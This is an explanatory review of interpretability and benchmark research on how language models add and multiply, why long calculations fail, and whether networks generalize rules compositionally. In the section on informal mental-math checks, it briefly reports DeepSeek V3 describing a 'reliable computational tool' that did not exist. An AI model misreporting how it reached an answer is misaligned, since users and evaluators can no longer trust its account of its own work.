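The researchers used activation patching to find which components of the model matter for arithmetic. They ran the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, but replaced one component's output with the output it had produced for another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this moved the model's answer from 158 toward 38, the component mattered. The components they identified form a circuit, a set of components that together carry out the computation. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, attention heads bring the numbers and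 the operation to the final position, and later layers work out the answer there. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the full model's performance.

About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for correct answers. The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of heuristic, such as rules about evenness or the range of the result. When they turned off the neurons for one type of heuristic at a time, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the covered problems because several heuristics support each answer. In Pythia, turning off 25 well-chosen neurons per layer for each problem reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

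The problems that the Llama model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. A shortage of heuristics therefore didn't cause the wrong answers. In Pythia, the heuristics built up gradually over training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

The knock-out tests show that the neurons matter, but it is less clear whether "heuristic" is the right name for what they do together. Nikankin and colleagues defined the heuristic types themselves and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped enough with the expected pattern. Someone looking for other patterns might describe the same neurons differently.

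### Adding on several clocks

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a different description of two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and also describes Llama 3.1 8B. The paper covers all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, of which Llama answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

They found that the models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles. A circle with period 10 works like a clock with ten hours, on which 6, 16 and 26 share a position. The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. For each period T, two coordinates, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), give the position of a number a. The four circles and the number's size make nine coordinates in total.

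To add two numbers, a model can turn each clock by the second number, starting from the first. For 36 + 59:

| Clock | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Period 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The last clock shows 95, but neighboring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the clock with period 10, they are 36 degrees apart. If the last clock only narrows the answer to between 92 and 98, the 5 on the period-10 clock identifies it as 95. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, suggests that this is why the model has both clocks, but leaves the question open.

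A model may not use a pattern found in its internal state, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J does. They gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's internal representation with one rebuilt from the right number's nine coordinates. At the most effective layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the right number's complete representation. A standard statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13, and a smooth curve without any circles raised it by 3.09. Removing the nine coordinates did about as much damage as removing the whole representation.

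In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 produce the circles for the sum, and the remaining layers turn them into an answer. The researchers could not isolate how the model combines the circles, but they hypothesize that it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). The coordinates for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other models, so Llama may use other methods as well as the clocks.

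### The same mechanism for months and numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights uses the same mechanism to calculate 6 + 8 and to work out which month is six months after August. For the month question, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February.

The researchers tested this by moving the result of one calculation into another. When they inserted the part of the model's internal state that held the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. In the other direction, inserting the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model produce 14, without ever making it more likely to name a month. The method also worked for weekdays and hours, although accuracy on some of these tasks was only a little above 40% when the inserted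 state came from an ordinary sum.

This method also revealed correct sums behind wrong answers. The model often failed on questions such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. Yet for 63% of the month questions it got wrong, the transferred state produced the correct sum. In those cases the model had failed to convert the sum into a month, so judging it by its answers alone would underestimate its ability to add.

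Sometimes the transferred state produced 114 instead of 14. One would expect this error from a mechanism based on circles. All the periods the researchers found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) divide evenly into 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in a single layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. The neurons form separate groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle with a different period. Changing the number the circles represent also changed the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, but the researchers had to scale the circles up to ten times their natural size. This suggests to them that the circles may not fully control what happens in later layers.

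*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes similar evidence from word problems. Cheng and colleagues found that models first formed an abstract representation of the operation a problem called for and then carried it out. Different wordings of the same problem led to the same representation.

### Two paths in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a different method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a replacement model that imitates Claude's neurons with 30 million features, which are easier to interpret because each tends to respond to one recognizable thing. They could then trace which features influenced others in producing the answer to a given prompt.

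Such a trace is a hypothesis about Claude, because the replacement model is an imperfect copy. The researchers test a trace by suppressing or activating a group of features inside Claude itself and checking whether the rest of the computation changes as predicted. They label the groups before measuring the effect, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the result. They found the traces informative for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their published cases as examples of what the model can do, not as typical behavior.

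Claude's two parallel paths for 36 + 59, described earlier, one for the size of the sum and one for its last digit, resemble the clocks in the open models, but this does not show that Claude represents numbers on circles.

### Lookup, heuristics or an algorithm?

The findings on GPT-J, Pythia and Llama may contradict each other less than their labels suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 4 looks like a heuristic, because it responds to both 14 and 94. But a full set of such neurons, covering every remainder for several moduli, can determine the sum exactly. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that helps predict the answer without fully implementing the correct rule. Under that definition, the individual neurons can be heuristics even if the whole set implements the rule. The paper also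 cautions that analyses of this kind don't identify a model's mechanism uniquely.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) goes further and calls Llama's addition mechanism "a truly general and reliable algorithm" made up of parallel parts. Llama also uses the mechanism for months and hours, which is good evidence that it is general across topics. "Reliable" is too strong, since Llama got only 82% of the easier month questions right and the tests of ordinary addition covered numbers no larger than 100. Unlike carrying, which repeats one step as often as necessary, the circles produce the whole sum at once, and there is no obvious way to extend them to longer numbers.

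| Network | Best description | Evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, ordinary training | Partial rules | Learned the outer digits but got about 1% of its own training problems right | No working method for the middle digits |
| Two layers, implicit chain of thought | Algorithm for one size of problem | 100% on new problems, with products stored and retrieved | Trained and tested on four-digit numbers only |
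| Transformers with Abacus Embeddings | Algorithm for addition | 99.1% on longer sums of up to 100 digits after training on 20 | The labels line up the columns |
| GPT-J, Pythia and Llama | Heuristics that combine into an approximate algorithm | Knock-out and transfer tests | Short numbers, with frequent errors in GPT-J and Pythia |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Probably a similar combination | Traced paths for size and last digit | Method works for about a quarter of prompts |

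The models don't use a lookup table of whole problems in any of these cases, though several cases include small memorized parts. What a model learns depends heavily on its training. The two small networks in the first rows had the same design and were given the same problems, but only one learned to multiply.

The studies of GPT-J, Pythia and Llama all used numbers that fit in a single token. With longer numbers, a model must also match up the right groups of digits and pass carries between them. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model such as Gemma 2, which reads every digit as a separate token, needs extra steps even for two-digit sums.

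## How well do recent models handle long arithmetic, and why do they still make errors?

Language models can now multiply much longer numbers than GPT-4 could in 2023, but how long depends on whether they must answer immediately, can write out their reasoning first, or can run code. Many published tests don't establish which of these conditions applied, which may explain why some results seem to conflict.

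### Answering at once

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looked for the largest range in which a model makes no mistakes. Sato told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to answer with only the integer, gave it no tools, and worked upward through every product. GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right. It first failed at 127 × 82, answering 10,314 instead of 10,414.

A single error ends the error-free range, so this measure is much stricter than accuracy. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99, but its error-free range ended at 42. The limit also depends on the wording of the prompt. For a smaller model in the same family, it varied between 26 and 43 across five wordings.

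Accuracy on longer numbers varies widely between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) gave models ten solved examples and tested their immediate answers to four-digit by four-digit multiplication problems. GPT-5.2 got 33.2% right, Claude Opus 4.6 65.7%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0% and GPT-5.5 98.5%. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 4% on problems of this size. There are 81 million such problems, so stored answers can't plausibly account for scores near 100%.

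Sato also looked for signs of memorization in seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, by counting how often each product up to 99 × 99 appeared in C4, a large collection of web text. The correlation between a product's frequency and a correct answer was 0.27 in the smallest model and 0.04 in the largest. The share of wrong answers that missed by a multiple of 10, up to 100, was 58% in the smallest model and 90% in the largest. These errors leave the last digit correct, as a slip in carrying would. Sato concluded that the models shift from memory to an algorithm as they grow.

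Both findings are weaker than they look. A model that gets only 1.4% of problems wrong has too few errors to show a high correlation. Even if every error fell on the rarest products, the correlation would be about 0.20, compared with a maximum of about 0.86 for the smallest model, which got 45% wrong. As a share of these maximums, the correlation fell from about 31% to about 18%, a much smaller change than in the raw correlation. The two paths in Claude would also produce answers with the right last digit and roughly the right size, so such answers don't show that a model carries.

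In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five open models, each with up to about 3 billion weights, on 16,991 multiplication problems without letting them write out steps. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit problems right, but across the whole set its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. Accuracy was lower on problems with more carries, though the largest problem size had too few problems without carries to allow a comparison.

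When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one 92.7% of the time. Random guessing would match parity 44.4% of the time, since four of the nine possible wrong digits share the right digit's parity. A model would be expected to make this error if it represented numbers on several clocks and read the clock with period 2 more reliably than the one with period 10. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one instead. The parity effect was weaker in a smaller Qwen model (69.5%) and absent in models from Meta and Google, so it may be peculiar to one family. Bolton and colleagues did not examine the models' internal computations to confirm the explanation.

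### Longer multiplication

Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, tested two OpenAI models on long multiplication in 2024. GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers, while the newer o1, which reasons in writing before it answers, struggled beyond nine digits. In an interview for the university's *Q&A with the Experts*, also published by AIhub as *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Deng said that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily move on to ten, while a model trained on up to nine digits typically can't. The interview does not give the number of problems or make clear whether the models could use tools. Since OpenAI has not fully disclosed its training data, nobody outside the company can tell whether o1's training examples stopped at nine digits or its errors just became frequent beyond that length.

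A larger study appeared in April 2026. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models from several companies 10,000 problems as text, as images and, where possible, as audio. They rated difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in a problem by the number of digits that aren't zero. For example, 47 × 36 has a load of 4 × 4 = 16. Two numbers of n digits each, without zeros, have a load of 4n². For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts the chance of a correct answer from the load. For typed problems without zeros, these curves imply the following accuracies:

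| Model | Three digits × three | Four × four | Five × five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 21% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | under 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no errors observed | no errors observed | no errors observed |

The models could read the digits in images and recordings more than 99% of the time even when they failed to multiply them, so misreading the digits was not the main cause of their errors.

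Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in the original range, so Balter and colleagues gave it harder problems. It began to make errors at a load of about 360, equivalent to multiplying two ten-digit numbers with one zero each. It also produced at least ten times as much output as the other models and took over an hour for each format, while they took minutes. This suggests that it wrote out long calculations, but Balter and colleagues do not report the models' reasoning settings, and they leave tests with tools to later work. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models may therefore come mostly from how much each one wrote.

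The newest models did even better in the June 2026 update of *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal check that gives each model the same seven multiplication problems five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including a product of two nine-digit numbers. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10 right.

This result is only a rough indication. The 35 answers cover seven problems, most of them with digits in a simple pattern, such as 1,234 × 5,678 and 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. The problems have been online since May 2025, so their answers may have entered the training data. The check also does not establish whether the models could run code. A model's own description of its method wouldn't settle this, since DeepSeek V3's output referred to a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist.

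The apparent progress since 2025 is also uncertain. *are llms any good at mental math* originally gave average scores across models that fell from 96% on 12 × 12 to 58% on a five-digit by four-digit problem and 0% on the nine-digit one. But the software had rounded the expected answer to this hardest problem and could have marked a correct answer wrong, and nobody reran the older models after the correction.

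The two sources report very different results for the GPT-5.4 family. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 30 out of 35 in the informal check, so it must have correctly answered at least 10 of the 15 questions with six or more digits. But the fitted curve for the full-sized GPT-5.4 implies almost no success at five digits. A smaller version is unlikely to be that much better at arithmetic, so the two tests probably differed in how much the models could reason or in whether they could use tools. There seems to be no large test of the 2026 models on products of ten or more digits that records their reasoning settings and rules out tools.

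### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

Addition is easier to analyze than multiplication because each column involves only two digits and a carry. Bie and colleagues at Google gave six leading models from 2024 and 2025 the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They used 100 random problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits and accepted a response if any number in it was the correct sum. Every model's accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models were already wrong noticeably often at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones.

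The models were prompted to answer immediately, but some, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, can reason before the visible part of their response. The study does not report whether they did, so it is unclear whether its results measure performance with or without reasoning.

Most of the wrong answers were due to two kinds of error. In a misalignment error, the model adds the right digits in the wrong columns. If it shifted the second number in 4,836 + 2,759 one place to the right, it would add 48,360 and 2,759 and get 51,119. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. The tens column of the same sum adds up to 9 (3 + 5 plus a carried 1), so an unneeded carry there would change the correct answer, 7,595, to 7,695. Together, the two kinds accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and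 62.9% of those by GPT-5. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while misalignment was more common in the other two.

Misalignment seems to depend partly on how a model's tokenizer splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, so 12,345,678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. It was significantly more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end. Both numbers in a problem had the same length, so they split in the same places, which suggests that the short group itself causes trouble. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned a number, they most often shifted it by three places, or one full token. The Gemini models, which appear to read each digit separately, typically shifted it by one. But models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, perhaps because they have more tokens to keep track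 of. Splitting every number into single digits would therefore not solve the problem.

The carrying errors looked largely random. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many close carries a model got right before its first error. If each close carry has the same independent chance p of error, the chance of getting exactly i right before the first error is p(1 − p)^i. The results for Google's Gemma 3 matched this formula best. Several other models were less likely than predicted to make an error at the last close carry, near the end of the number.

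Bie and colleagues concluded that the models had not found a reliable way to add and were relying on error-prone strategies. To count as misaligned, an answer had to match at least the first six digits of the shifted sum, which would happen by chance about 0.002% of the time. A model that produces those six digits has lined up the numbers wrongly but then added them correctly, including the carries. A table of remembered sums would not produce this mistake, so the mistake is good evidence that the models had learned to add column by column but often failed to keep track of position.

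### Running code

Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect at every length up to 100 digits when it could run code. It usually wrote a short Python program to compute the sum. Its few mistakes occurred when it didn't use the program or copied the result incorrectly. These scores measure whether the model runs code when it needs to and does so correctly.

Sato points out that a model with a calculator may not use it for small numbers. GPT-5.2 got 127 × 82 wrong when it answered at once, and a model might easily treat such a problem as too simple to need code. Easy steps in a longer task could therefore still cause errors even when the difficult calculations are reliable.

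Other tools leave the arithmetic to the model. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, a small network trained on sums of at most five digits added numbers of up to 1,000 digits by using an outside memory to look up digits and record its progress. The network still had to add the digits and carry, because the memory did no calculation. This suggests that much of the difficulty of long sums is keeping track of one's place.

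### How small errors add up

Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method requires 400 products of single digits. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all of them succeed with probability p^400. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to calculate the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

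H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Chance of 400 correct steps | Steps until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 67% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 96% | 6,931 |

A model that gets 99% of steps right will almost always fail at this multiplication, even if it follows the correct procedure. Cutting its error rate to a tenth lets it handle calculations about ten times as long. Improving from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step therefore raises its success rate on this multiplication from near zero to two in three, although the improvement would look insignificant on a test of single steps.

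Yann LeCun used the same calculation in 2023 as a general argument against autoregressive models. If each token has some chance of making the answer wrong, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. Sinha and colleagues explain that this assumes the error rate is constant, errors at different steps are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake.

Dziri and colleagues had given two more careful versions of this argument alongside their multiplication experiments. The first concerns a task that combines many separate results, such as the digit products in a multiplication. If each result has an independent chance of being wrong and wrong results rarely combine into a correct answer, the chance of failure approaches 1 exponentially as the number of results grows. The second concerns a task that applies one step over and over. Let ε be the chance of an error when the current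 value is right, and c the chance of returning to the right value when it is wrong. If q is the probability that the current value is right, then after the next step it is

(1 − ε)q + c(1 − q).

Over many steps, the probability that the model has the right value settles at c / (c + ε), where ε is the chance of an error at each step and c is the chance of recovering from one. With an error rate of 1% and a 0.1% chance of recovery, the model has the right value about 9% of the time. Dziri and colleagues were considering tasks where recovery is unlikely, because a correct step applied to a wrong value rarely gives the right result.

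The formula applies whether the model recovers by luck or by checking its work, so it also shows how much checking could help. With the same 1% error rate, a model that had a 10% chance of noticing and repairing a mistake at each step would have a long-run success rate of 91%.

Arithmetic answers are often easy to check. One old method, casting out nines, compares remainders after division by 9, which are easy to find by adding up digits. For 127 × 82, both factors leave a remainder of 1, so the product must also leave 1. GPT-5.2's answer of 10,314 leaves 0, so it must be wrong. A model that wrote out this check could catch its mistake and try again, but a model that has to answer at once can't. The argument from accumulating errors is therefore weaker for models that reason at length than for models that answer immediately.

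### Does a sharp drop rule out an algorithm?

In the study by Balter and colleagues, GPT-5.4's fitted accuracy falls too fast for random errors alone to explain. The fitted curve gives 68% accuracy when multiplying two four-digit numbers, which requires 16 digit products. Multiplying two five-digit numbers requires 25, so if independent errors in those products were the only problem, accuracy would be 0.68^(25/16), or about 55%. The curve gives less than 1%. Its shape partly reflects the formula the researchers chose, but they also observed accuracy close to zero for many models at high loads.

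Such a drop could occur because a model has learned a rule that works only up to a certain length, or because it has learned a general procedure but has too little space for the intermediate steps. A model that writes little has nowhere to record its partial products and must do more of the work inside each forward pass. Written reasoning should therefore help a model that lacks space much more than one that lacks a general method. The results for GPT-4o and o1 fit the second explanation, as does the contrast between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the models that wrote less. But these models also differ in their training. A cleaner test would give one model the same long problems with several limits on how much it could write.

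### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple, seemed to show that written reasoning doesn't remove the limit. The researchers tested models that reason before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 disks need 255.

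In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. As the models approached that size, they wrote less reasoning, even though most were far below their output limits. They still failed at about the same size when given the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or for a puzzle with checkers. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop problem-solving methods that generalize beyond a certain complexity.

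One objection was that the longest solutions would not fit into the permitted output. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports preliminary tests with 15 disks, which need 32,767 moves. Claude, o3 and Gemini models were asked to write a program that prints the solution instead of listing every move, and they succeeded with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) sets out a related explanation, that a model may expect the full solution to be too long and stop trying, which would account for the shorter reasoning.

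Output limits can explain only the failures on the largest puzzles. The prompt required a complete list of moves in both the reasoning and the final answer. At roughly ten tokens per move, the two lists would need about 80,000 tokens for 12 disks, more than the 64,000 available to Claude and DeepSeek, but only about 5,000 for eight disks. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks and noted that the models began to fail at seven or eight. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

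The success with programs is also hard to interpret, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model may have learned the program from its training data. Shojaee and colleagues made this point when they defended their decision to exclude tools. They compared tool use to letting a student use software in an integration exam, where the teacher wants to see whether the student understands the method. But the program shows that a model can have a correct general solution available and still fail to list thousands of moves correctly.

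Critics also found a flaw in the river-crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents share a boat and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. With a boat for three people, six or more pairs cannot cross, so some of the tasks the models failed had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases and argued that their conclusion still held because most models already failed with three pairs, which need 11 moves to cross.

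The river puzzle is the study's main evidence for memorization. Claude made about 100 correct moves in some Tower of Hanoi puzzles but only about four in the river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have had little practice with them, though this remains a guess without access to the training data. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* argues instead that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require a search among several options. Shojaee and colleagues replied that an 11-move river puzzle still has few possibilities to search.

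Larger puzzles made each move less reliable, so random slips at a constant rate do not explain the results either. At a constant rate, a model that solved the five-disk puzzle (31 moves) 95% of the time would solve the eight-disk puzzle (255 moves) about 66% of the time. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks but had almost no success with eight. Its first mistake came after move 100 with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens did not prevent the collapse, which came slightly earlier for the Tower of Hanoi.

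### When the plan is already given

Sinha and colleagues argued that the models in Apple's study had the correct plan, since they followed it for many moves before making a mistake. To test how well models carry out a plan, the researchers designed a task that requires almost no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in it. At every turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number, and adds that to a running total.

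All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Without written reasoning, even the best model, which has 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant 99% success rate per turn, that chance would have stayed at about 50% or higher through 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required the same knowledge of every model.

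Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the context became longer. To find another cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. The model was more likely to make a mistake at turn 100 when the history contained more mistakes. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the way it has gone so far. Larger models were no less affected. Self-conditioning violates LeCun's assumption that errors are independent, and it makes long tasks harder than his formula predicts.

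When models reasoned before each answer, earlier mistakes did not make later ones more likely. Reasoning also allowed models to carry out many more steps in a single response. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without it, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing that many steps, the standard Sinha and colleagues generally use, its average success rate per step would be about 99.97%.

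These results suggest that failure on a long problem is weak evidence that a model has not learned the procedure. The models were given the procedure and could perform every part of it, but most still failed after enough steps. However, looking up numbers and adding them is very simple, and a model that can repeat it 2,100 times may still be unable to work out a method for itself.

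## Can neural networks apply known rules to new combinations of words?

A person who knows what "walk" and "walk twice" mean, then learns the verb "jump", can carry out "jump twice" without further teaching. Cognitive scientists call this ability systematicity, and Fodor and Pylyshyn based their case against neural networks on it.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the idea into a test called SCAN. It consists of 20,910 commands built from 13 English words, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turning left and then jumping, while "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times over. The researchers trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, on some of the commands and tested them on others. They tried 180 variants of the network, and the best averages were:

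| Test | Commands in training | Commands in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Longer commands | Up to 22 actions | 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| New use of "turn left" | "Turn left" alone, plus all commands without it | "Turn left twice" and so on | 90.3% |
| New verb "jump" | "Jump" alone, plus all commands without it | "Jump twice" and so on | 1.2% |

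The random test gives little evidence that the networks apply rules, for the same reason as Shintani's random fifth of the two-digit sums. Even when training covered only 2% of the commands, it included every test phrase without an "and" or "after", so the networks mostly had to join familiar phrases.

The networks made errors on longer commands partly because they stopped too early. When the best network was forced to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose to 60.2%.

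The gap between "turn left" and "jump" arises because the networks had been trained to produce the left turn in many other commands, such as "walk left", but to produce the jump only in response to the single word "jump". Inside one network, "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, where 1 is the maximum, while the command most similar to "jump" reached only 0.15, so the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs. Adding eight longer commands with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%, which is more examples than someone who had learned a rule for "twice" would need.

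Even the success with "turn left" was inconsistent. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left". However, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) soon reported that simpler or better-tuned networks could use a new verb to some extent, so the original scores were not a fixed limit.

### New words and new structures

In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) used a test closer to ordinary English. They trained networks, including a transformer, to translate sentences into logical formulas that record who did what to whom. The networks got 96% to 99% of test sentences right when these were similar to the training examples, but only 16% to 35% when they required new combinations.

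Most of the new combinations put a known word into a known structure. The training data might mention a hedgehog only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", while the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog." *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares this to filling in fixed templates.

Three of the 21 kinds of test required a new structure, and accuracy on these was zero or close to it. In one, the training data included phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and the test used them as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned." The other two nested phrases or clauses three to twelve levels deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced," while the training sentences had at most two levels. In 90.3% of the errors on deeper nesting, the network ended its formula too early. Making the transformer five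 times larger did not help.

### How much of the failure came from the data?

*ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of the formulas strongly affect the scores. The formulas number each thing by its position in the sentence. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" were always objects, so they came late in the sentence and the networks never had to write them with low numbers. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) reports that adding filler words and moving phrases to the front of sentences raised accuracy on the new subjects from 0% to 20.5%.

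Moisio and colleagues suspected that a lack of variety mattered more. The original training data contained very few kinds of noun phrase, so they added others, without ever placing a phrase like "the cake on the table" in the subject:

| Training data (each row keeps the additions above it) | Accuracy on the new subjects |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of sentence, with 60% more examples | 1.7% |
| Subjects such as "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% |
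| The same kind of phrase as an object | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, such as "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The new tenses added no variety to the noun phrases, and the small gain from them was well within the variation between training runs. In a modified version of SCAN, new structures were no harder than new verbs once the training data had a similar variety of both.

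If a network's training data includes only one kind of long noun phrase, and only as an object, nothing in the data contradicts the narrow rule that such phrases are objects. Similarly, the training data for Marcus's copying network included no odd numbers. Some researchers therefore consider these tests unfair. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand a long subject whose exact structure is new to them. People do, but they have a lifetime of varied sentences behind them. The 92.4% result suggests that the near-zero scores of 2020 had more to do with narrow training data than with the transformer.

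### Breaking a command into parts

A pretrained language model can solve SCAN without further training if its prompt contains the right examples. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a version of GPT-3 eight examples of how to split a long command. For instance, "look opposite right thrice after walk" becomes "look opposite right", "look opposite right thrice" and "walk". The model then translated the pieces in order, with 14 worked translations and its own earlier answers in its context.

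On SCAN's longer commands, this method reached 99.7% accuracy, and seven of its 13 errors came from translating "after" as if it meant "and". With the same 14 translations and chain of thought, but without the splitting, accuracy was 16.2%.

Zhou and colleagues supplied much of the solution. They chose example translations that covered every meaning in SCAN, and their other examples taught the model where to split commands. The model also wrote repeated actions in shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 3, and a separate program expanded them, although the model could do this itself with 99.7% accuracy. The result is strong evidence that the model could apply rules it was given to longer commands, but weaker evidence that it could have found the rules unaided.

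Zhou and colleagues also had the model join the last letters of words in a list. Splitting the task raised accuracy on 12-word lists from 31.8% to 74.0%. Most of the remaining errors were dropped or repeated letters, slips that someone who knows the procedure would make.

Finding rules seems harder for models than applying them. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) judges models by how compactly and correctly they describe the rules behind a dataset. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 generally did better than models that answer directly, but still fell short in most settings.

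### Practice on invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to teach a network the general skill of using new words. They trained a small transformer, with 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 tasks, each with its own randomly generated language. In each task, the network read some examples and then carried out new instructions. Because a word could mean something different in the next task, the network had to work out meanings from the examples instead of remembering them.

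The researchers then gave the network and 25 people a language new to both. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle, "lug" meant a blue circle, and "kiki" meant swapping whatever came before and after it, so the answer to "dax kiki lug" was blue, red. After studying 14 examples, people got 80.7% of the new instructions right, and 72.5% of those with longer answers than any they had studied. The network scored 82.4% and 77.8% when it sampled its answers, and 100% when it always chose the most likely one. The network's scores come from the most systematic of ten training runs.

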